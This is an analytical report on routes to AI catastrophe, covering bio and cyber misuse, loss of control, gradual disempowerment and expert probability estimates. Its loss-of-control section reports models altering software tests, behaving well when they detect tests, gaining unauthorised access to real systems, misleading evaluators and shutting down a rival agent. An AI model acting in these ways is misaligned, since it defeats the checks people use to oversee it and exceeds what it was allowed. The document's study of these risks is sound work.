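A person or group that wanted to cause a pandemic with AI's help would have to choose or design a pathogen, obtain the materials, produce it in a laboratory and release it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI can already supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

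Researchers disagree about how much practical obstacles still protect people from deliberately caused pandemics. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a pandemic, 10% of them could learn how, and 1% of those could do the laboratory work. On average, one would succeed. If AI taught all 1,000 what to do but gave no practical help, 10 would succeed. If AI also raised the share who could do the laboratory work to 10%, 100 would succeed. Developers therefore learn more from trials in which novices do laboratory work than from written tests of a model's knowledge.

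Amodei says Anthropic has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI improves people's performance, and has blocked potential attempts at misuse. Anthropic benefits when people believe its safeguards are necessary. But the safeguards also block legitimate work, and Amodei says competitors use this against Anthropic when selling to biologists. A company would be less likely to accept that disadvantage if it thought the danger was imaginary.

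Developers usually combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, 0.1% get through all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, up to 10% do. Insurers have the same problem with correlated losses. Developers can reduce it by using filters that work in different ways. Filters offer little protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards more easily and that developers cannot recall a model after release.

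Insurers and central banks also assess AI-assisted cyberattacks, so this is the route the groups agree on most. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, but they are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The answer may vary by target, since a large bank can use AI to find and fix its own flaws, while a small water company may run old equipment that it cannot easily update.

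Evidence on manipulation comes mainly from experiments, in which AI-written content could change beliefs as effectively as human-written content. Bengio and colleagues found documented cases of real-world use but no widespread campaigns. Manipulation is a less direct route to catastrophe than a pathogen, because it does the most damage when it makes another danger worse, such as a war or a disputed election.

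### Losing control of an AI system

A sudden loss of control would require an AI system that could evade its controllers, for example by breaking into computers and hiding its actions. The system would also need a tendency to act against their wishes and enough access to do so.

Training could give an AI model goals its developers did not intend. Developers reward a model for results they can measure, and it may learn to produce those results instead of what they wanted. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to alter the tests. Many safety researchers add that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve after a shutdown. A model with an unintended goal might therefore seek power even if nobody trained it to do so.

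Critics reply that a model that cheats on one task may have picked up a bad habit without having any goal that lasts beyond that task. This objection is strong for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but weaker for agents that keep notes and work towards an objective for days, since developers build them to pursue goals persistently.

Testing may not reveal whether a model has unwanted aims, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model with such aims could behave well whenever it detected a test. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, but that the evidence was insufficient to say whether these systems' tendencies would lead to one as models improved.

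Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet.

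Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. That search missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. According to Mowshowitz, one of Calvin's criticisms concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", a position it later retracted.

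A model that has been told it is in a simulation may not be trying to harm anyone, so these cases are poor evidence of hostile aims. They are better evidence that models can get the opportunity to cause harm. One configuration error gave models access to real targets, the models were capable enough to break in, and Anthropic did not notice one of the intrusions for about seven months. In Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's terms, the cause was mainly organizational failure, but the same failure would have helped a rogue AI.

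Many researchers also worry that AI could speed up AI research. Better models would help build still better ones, and capabilities might grow faster than people could test them. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each generation makes research twice as fast. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next takes six months and the one after that three, and an endless series would finish within 24 months. But if each generation needs three times as much work as the last, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows down. Researchers disagree mainly about which pattern is closer to reality, and whether shortages of chips and electricity would stop the acceleration.

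There is now some evidence that AI development is accelerating. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. A doubling also doesn't show that AI will keep speeding up its own development, since the easiest research tasks may have been automated first.

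### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which METR has reviewed, covers misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a Japanese news article, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests under deliberately extreme conditions, Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work. When several agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival.

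Anthropic's case on misalignment consists of eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It considers the expected harm from known misalignment low, and undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all situations "very unlikely". It also expects its safeguards to prevent most catastrophic harm from problems that are known or appear only in certain situations.

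Anthropic's weakest claim is that its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if its models had unknown, pervasive misalignment. Its overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on such misalignment being absent, or on the models being too limited to act on it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also included a review by Claude, which is weak support because a misaligned model could not be trusted to report its own faults.

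Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

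An assurance that rests on a model's limited capabilities weakens as models improve, so it has to be checked again whenever they gain new capabilities. The same METR reviewers might reach a different conclusion about a more capable model six months later, even if Anthropic's safeguards had not changed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May 2026, METR had similarly found that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

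The October review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November work, but its reliance on companies' cooperation is still a problem, and Mother Jones notes that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

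Better access would not solve every problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post giving her own views, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. AI evaluators don't yet have a figure equivalent to the agreed minimum that examiners use to check a bank's capital.

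### How smaller harms could accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that AI could cause catastrophe in two ways. In the decisive case, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative case, many smaller AI-related harms interact and weaken society until a triggering event leads to irreversible collapse.

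Suppose a society can withstand a shock of up to 100 units. Fabricated news reduces trust in officials, unemployment strains public budgets, and companies dismiss the people who know how to run essential systems by hand. Repeated cyberattacks and growing surveillance do similar damage. If each of these five harms permanently lowers the limit by 15, it falls to 25. A power failure of 30, which the society could once have withstood, can now cause a collapse. Investigators would probably blame the power failure, and an incident database might never show its connection to the earlier harms.

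This makes accumulative risk hard to measure and hard to disprove. The example assumes the damage is permanent, but societies adapt. People become more suspicious after a wave of fraud, and governments create new benefits after mass layoffs. The last step is the least certain, because an existential catastrophe requires that societies be unable to rebuild, and they have rebuilt after wars and state collapse.

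*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many AI systems involved and effects that are not proportional to their causes. In one of the paper's pathways, widespread use of AI puts people out of paid work until they cannot afford basic necessities. Preventing this would mostly mean managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs, because no single faulty model would cause it.

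Evidence for the early steps is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, although other studies found declining employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These results suggest that people can lose skills and vigilance, but they fall far short of showing that a society could become unable to recover from a power failure.

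### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific account of how people could lose influence without a takeover or even a single transformative advance. It first explains why governments, markets and culture serve human interests. People influence them explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives people influence even when nobody consults them.

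Dependence on people has never guaranteed good treatment, since slave owners and feudal lords depended on the people they exploited. The argument only requires that dependence gives people some bargaining power, for example through strikes. Countries with large oil revenues are a partial test, because their governments need less tax from citizens. Many of these countries are authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

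The next premise is that AI will replace people in much of this work and decision-making. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, so handing decisions to AI can make sense even to managers who would prefer to keep people in charge. Many economists expect new kinds of work to appear. According to Bengio and colleagues, the disagreement depends partly on whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. If it doesn't, people will keep much of their bargaining power and the argument will be considerably weaker.

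Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose influence as they participate less. Citizens could still vote, but they might rely on AI for information about candidates, and officials might rely on it to write and carry out policy. AI could also pursue existing incentives more aggressively. For example, a news company that already profits from outrage could use AI to find the most effective way to provoke each reader.

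Owning the AI systems would help people by letting them live on the profits, but their ownership would depend on courts and governments continuing to enforce it. If the state no longer needed its citizens' taxes, labour or military service, their property rights would depend more on the goodwill of whoever controlled it.

Another objection is that people would remain in charge if AI systems faithfully obeyed their users. I find this persuasive for individuals but less so for society as a whole.

 

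Even if each company's AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the combined result could be one that nobody chose. For example, every company might use AI to lobby for rules that weakened public oversight. But faithful AI advisers could also help voters notice the problem and organise against it. The least settled question in the debate is probably which effect would be stronger.

In this argument, people who lose influence in one area also become more likely to lose it in others. Companies that need fewer workers gain economic power, which they can use to shape public opinion and legislation. Weaker laws then make it harder to limit that power. But institutions can also restrain one another. People who lose their jobs can vote for governments that tax AI companies, as long as they do so while their votes still affect policy.

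Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and therefore an existential catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises an assumption behind this argument and Kasirzadeh's, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. AI development needs investors, chip factories, electricity and paying customers. If mass unemployment led to unrest and a collapse in spending, AI progress could slow, and people might have time to recover some influence.

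This objection makes a smooth decline less likely but doesn't rule out disempowerment. AI companies could sell mainly to other companies and governments, and a slowdown would not automatically restore lost skills or weakened institutions. Researchers could test the earlier premises by tracking workers' share of national income and how many important decisions nobody reviews. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and more data collection.

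### Which routes each kind of assessment covers

The table compares the routes to catastrophe in safety research with those in the surveys, insurers' scenarios and official reviews described earlier. The official reviews are the financial authorities' reports and the UK's risk register, but not the EU Code.

| Route | Global risk surveys | Insurers' scenarios | Official reviews | Safety research |
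|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a shared provider | Indirectly, under other headings | Central | Central | Hardly |
| Same error at many firms | No | Central | Yes, mainly in trading | Partly, as unreliable models |
| Fall in prices of AI-related assets | Under asset bubbles | Through insurers' investments | Central | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass job losses | Yes | Briefly | Briefly | Yes |
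| False information and manipulation | Yes | Mainly as fraud | Hardly | Yes |
| Accidental war between automated forces | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI-assisted biological or chemical weapon | Not among the Forum's AI stories | Named, but mostly beyond private cover | No separate AI rating | Central |
| Sudden loss of control | Mentioned | Named, but mostly beyond private cover | No | Central |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | No | No | Yes |
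| AI that hides its aims or sabotages safety work | No | No | No | Central |

Only safety researchers examine in detail how an AI system might hide its aims from its developer. The evidence comes from tests that AI companies run internally and that insurers and central banks rarely see. The risk reports contain almost all the discussion of falling asset prices and of how a provider's outage would affect payments or claims. A safety researcher could reasonably leave these topics out, since markets and payment systems usually recover.

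The World Economic Forum is closer to safety research than insurers are, because its report includes gradual disempowerment and accidental war. However, it discusses control in less technical terms than safety researchers do. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business* quotes its warning that the convergence of machine learning and quantum computing "may lead to situations in which humans lose control", whereas safety researchers' main arguments do not depend on quantum computers.

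The routes can also affect one another in ways that none of these assessments covers well. For example, a regulator might discover that a widely used model is dangerous and want to shut it down immediately. If thousands of companies depend on that model for payments, medical records and customer service, the shutdown would cause the kind of outage insurers fear, and officials might delay it for that reason. Tested fallback systems would therefore reduce insurers' losses and make it easier to stop a dangerous model.

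## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe set against risk rankings

Safety researchers can describe how AI might cause a catastrophe, but they have no past cases from which to calculate its likelihood. Survey organisers and forecasting groups therefore ask people for their own estimates, a method known as elicitation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people that range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Some of that spread is real disagreement. The rest arises because one person may be estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 and another the chance that people permanently lose power at any date.

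### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among the 1,321 people who received this version of the question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the same survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

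Journalists and campaigners can quote either the mean or the median. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. For example, if 90 people say 5% and 10 say 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 12.5%.

The question also has no end date, and it combines extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects people to lose their influence slowly over 200 years should give a high answer, even if they think nobody will die as a result. When the question was limited to the next 100 years, the mean answer was 14.4%.

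AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median estimate doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

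Much of that doubling probably comes from rounding. People tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so the median moves in jumps. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median at 10%. The mean, which does not jump like this, rose by about two percentage points.

Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to find researchers. Selection can have a very large effect. People attending a Harvard event on existential risk answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before the event began, and their mean estimate was 50.5%.

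Selection is an even greater problem with estimates that insiders volunteer. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who gave a chance above 10% within the next decade, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to regulate or slow AI.

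Irving also appears in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its interviewees are not representative of employees in general. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Their views are still worth hearing because they know more than most about unreleased models.

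### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, used a more demanding method in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting contests, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI and biology. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then debated with others from their own group and later in mixed groups, revising their forecasts as they went.

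The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at about 3%, nearly eight times as high. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasive reasoning, did not close the gap. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the superforecasters' figure for its second most optimistic scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental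 and physical work.

| Catastrophe by the end of | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. These figures are not comparable with the AI Impacts results because "catastrophe" here includes the death of a tenth of humanity, which might not be existential, and excludes permanent disempowerment without mass death.

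LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, compared with 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters thus considered such an event more likely than the experts did, although in 2022 they had considered extinction much less likely than the experts did.

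Organisers can score forecasts of near-term events by comparing them with what happened. In the common Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened, and survival would be only weak evidence about which forecaster is more credible. If humanity survives to 2100, the superforecaster who said 0.38% gets a penalty of 0.00001 and the specialist who said 3% gets 0.0009. Someone who had found the two equally credible should then favour the superforecaster by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

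Organisers sometimes reward people for predicting other forecasters' answers, but this measures agreement rather than accuracy and can produce confusing results. An early LEAP report presented one such answer as a probability. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording after critics objected. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will describe AI in 2030 as closest to the "rapid" scenario.

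### Why a ranking cannot give a probability

The World Economic Forum's average ratings on its seven-point scale can hide a small chance of disaster. Suppose one respondent thinks AI has a 95% chance of doing moderate harm, which she would rate 4, and a 5% chance of causing extinction, which she would rate 7. Her expected score is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 7 = 4.15. Another respondent is certain that AI will do fairly serious but limited harm, and rates it 5. His score is higher than hers, although he gives extinction no chance.

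The survey would hide even more because respondents can give only whole numbers. The first respondent would probably answer 4. If she changed her estimate of the chance of extinction to 10%, her expected score would be 4.30, and she would still answer 4. The scale also stops at 7, so an event a thousand times worse than one rated 7 would get the same rating.

Experts' actual answers show the same effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over the next five years. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

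The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers the same average severity, 3.49, but they gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome and competition 16.6%. The margins of error overlap, so some of this gap may be chance. Much larger gaps are possible between risks with the same average, though. An expert who is evenly split between levels 3 and 4 gives an average of 3.5 and a 0% chance of catastrophe, while one who puts 25% on each of levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives the same average and a 25% chance of catastrophe.

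These percentages are based on a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the tournament's 3% for the whole century, so they are less alarming than they look in comparison. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no further measures. They warn against adding these probabilities together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. If all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10%. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the study's leaders, who said that the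 nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. The comparison is fair as a statement of what society accepts, but the AI experts relied on judgement, without the kind of failure rates for pumps and engines that engineers in those industries can use.

### Extinction risk and the one-in-200-year loss

Insurers think in annual probabilities. To convert a probability P over n years into a constant annual one, the formula is:

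Annual chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

A 3% chance of extinction over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is equivalent to a constant annual chance of about 0.04%, or one in 2,400. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200, an annual chance of 0.5%. A constant annual chance of 0.5% would add up to 31% by 2100. The table converts the other estimates to annual chances in the same way.

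| Event and source | Estimate | Average annual chance | One year in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters in 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 19,000 |
| Over 10% of people die, LEAP experts, slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% | 3,700 |
| Extinction, AI specialists in 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 2,400 |
| Over 10% of people die, LEAP experts, rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 700 |
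| EU capital standard for insurers | 31% by 2100 | 0.5% | 200 |
| Extinction, Hubinger | Over 10% in ten years | Over 1% | 95 or fewer |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, LEAP experts | 62% by 2050 | 4% | 25 |

An insurer that accepted the AI specialists' 3% estimate could follow the capital rules and still leave extinction out of its model, but it would have to include the smaller event in the last row. LEAP's $100 billion threshold equals the direct damage in AIUC's catastrophe scenario, although an event that caused 50 deaths and far less damage would also qualify. Hubinger's estimate would also meet the one-in-200 standard on frequency.

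The calculation assumes that the danger is the same every year, which few people believe. The LEAP experts' answers for rapid progress imply an annual chance of about 0.25% up to 2030, 0.2% from then until 2050, and 0.1% afterwards, all below 0.5%. But if the AI specialists' whole 3% fell within a single five-year period, the annual chance in those years would be 0.6%, or one in 165.

The capital standard also applies to an insurer's total losses, not to each danger separately. A dozen unrelated dangers, each with a one-in-2,400 chance of ruining the insurer in a given year, would together have about a 0.5% chance of ruining it, so the insurer can't ignore all such dangers at once.

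Most importantly, the rule limits how often an insurer may run out of capital, not how much harm follows. This makes sense for insurers, since no policyholders would be left to claim after extinction, but much less sense for governments. With a world population of 8.2 billion, an annual chance of 0.04% is equivalent to an average of about 3.4 million deaths a year, and the superforecasters' estimate to about 420,000. Although extinction would kill nobody in almost every year, either average would place it among the world's serious causes of death.

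### What the scoring of AI forecasts implies

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100, but the same kinds of forecaster have a track record of predicting AI progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who is also on the LEAP panel, scored 18 months of these predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

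Most forecasters expected AI to complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one such problem, found by its AI agents, in September 2026.

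Other reviews are more favorable to forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close to the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, later revised to about 75%.

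An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 combines the chance that AI becomes very powerful with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Todd's results are relevant mainly to the first. Suppose a forecaster accepts the LEAP medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress and ignores the scenarios in between. If she gives rapid progress a 10% chance, her estimate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. If recent progress persuades her to raise that chance to 50%, her estimate rises to 6%.

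Forecasters who gave low estimates partly because they expected slow progress should therefore raise them, perhaps severalfold. But even if this forecaster were certain of rapid progress, her estimate would rise only to 10%. To reach Irving's 50%, she would have to believe that powerful AI is far more dangerous than the median expert thinks, and mathematics benchmark scores can't show whether it is.

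The superforecasters have a better record on the effects of AI. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid technical progress have been right, but the transformation they also predicted has yet to appear. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that company data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. This evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it is less reassuring about catastrophe, which could come from one misuse of a capability that most companies hardly use.

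The superforecasters Todd discusses may also be different people from those in the 2022 tournament. Their errors are evidence about a method and a kind of forecaster, but they do not prove that any particular estimate of 0.38% was careless.

### The dispute over putting numbers on extinction

Safety researchers object that risk surveys and insurance leave out the outcomes that matter most. The severity scale stops at 7, policies have limits, and the capital standard excludes losses rarer than one year in 200. This criticism is mostly correct, but insurers can reply that they are not trying to estimate the danger to humanity. The Forum has a weaker defence because it claims to cover risks to the whole world and could easily add a separate question about the chance of extreme outcomes.

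The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposite criticism, that extinction probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of a reference class of similar drivers. AI-caused extinction has no reference class, and there is no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters also have no track record on such events, and their success at predicting elections and wars is little evidence that they can distinguish a 0.4% chance from a 3% chance.

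The evidence supports doubts about the precision of these estimates. The specialists and superforecasters in the tournament still disagreed widely after long debate. Informal estimates also vary between sources. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate at about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts it at 10% to 20%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to their definitions of harm levels could have moved individual risks above or below their 10% line.

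Agreement between estimates can mislead too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among people. But the models were trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about these surveys, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

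Supporters of the estimates reply that a government has to decide with or without a number, and that doing nothing because the probability is unknown amounts to treating it as low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody can find an objective probability but argues that experts' subjective estimates are still useful for setting priorities. Insurers also estimate losses from events with few past cases, such as nuclear accidents. However, they can study the reactor and its safety systems, while researchers disagree about whether some steps in the AI scenarios are possible.

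How much the exact probability of catastrophe matters depends on the decision. Requiring companies to report dangerous tests or secure their models is a small burden compared with the potential harm, so it could be worthwhile whether the probability is 0.38% or 3%. Stopping AI development for 20 years would delay medical treatments and economic growth, so the case for it could depend on whether the probability is 0.38%, 3% or 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against policies that require large sacrifices and whose justification depends on a particular probability.

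The two sides also disagree about whose judgement to trust. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little familiarity with basic ideas in AI safety. Their low estimates may therefore reflect unfamiliarity with the arguments. But people who were already worried about AI are more likely to study its safety, so the high estimates of people who know the subject well may partly reflect their earlier views.

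| Kind of assessment | Horizon | What respondents know best | Consequence of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global risk surveys | One to ten years | Their own industry or field | None |
| Insurance policies | Usually one year | Claims and contracts | Financial loss, up to the policy limit |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Often no end date | Machine learning | None |
| Tournaments and panels | Up to 2100 | Forecasting or AI | A worse score, but only on questions that resolve soon |
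| Insiders' public estimates | From three years to unstated | Advanced models | Possible harm to their reputation |

Insurers have the best incentive to be accurate, but only about losses within the next year and below their policy limits. AI insiders may have an interest in what people believe, although they know the technology best. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom Palisade interviewed, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

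### Whether the 2026 rankings reflect fear of catastrophe

AI's rise in the 2026 rankings mostly reflects nearer-term harms. AXA's respondents named rights, bias, data misuse and jobs as their main worries about AI. Allianz and the actuaries asked about risks to an industry or an employer, and few respondents would list human extinction as one of those. In the Forum's survey, AI rose among the likely crises of 2026, but its position in the ten-year ranking, where fears of catastrophe would be most likely to appear, had barely changed since 2024.

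The timing also fits this explanation. Allianz finished its survey in November 2025 and AXA in June 2026, before the wave of warnings from AI company staff in September 2026. Those warnings followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The warnings could affect the 2027 rankings but cannot explain the earlier rise.

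Even among AI researchers, more worry about nearer-term harms than about catastrophe. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

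Respondents may still think catastrophe is possible, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and spend more time worrying about deepfakes, which are already here. Some of the 28% of the Forum's respondents who gave AI the highest severity rating over ten years may have had extinction in mind. The Forum could find out by asking, as LEAP does, for the probability of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people and of one that kills a tenth of humanity.
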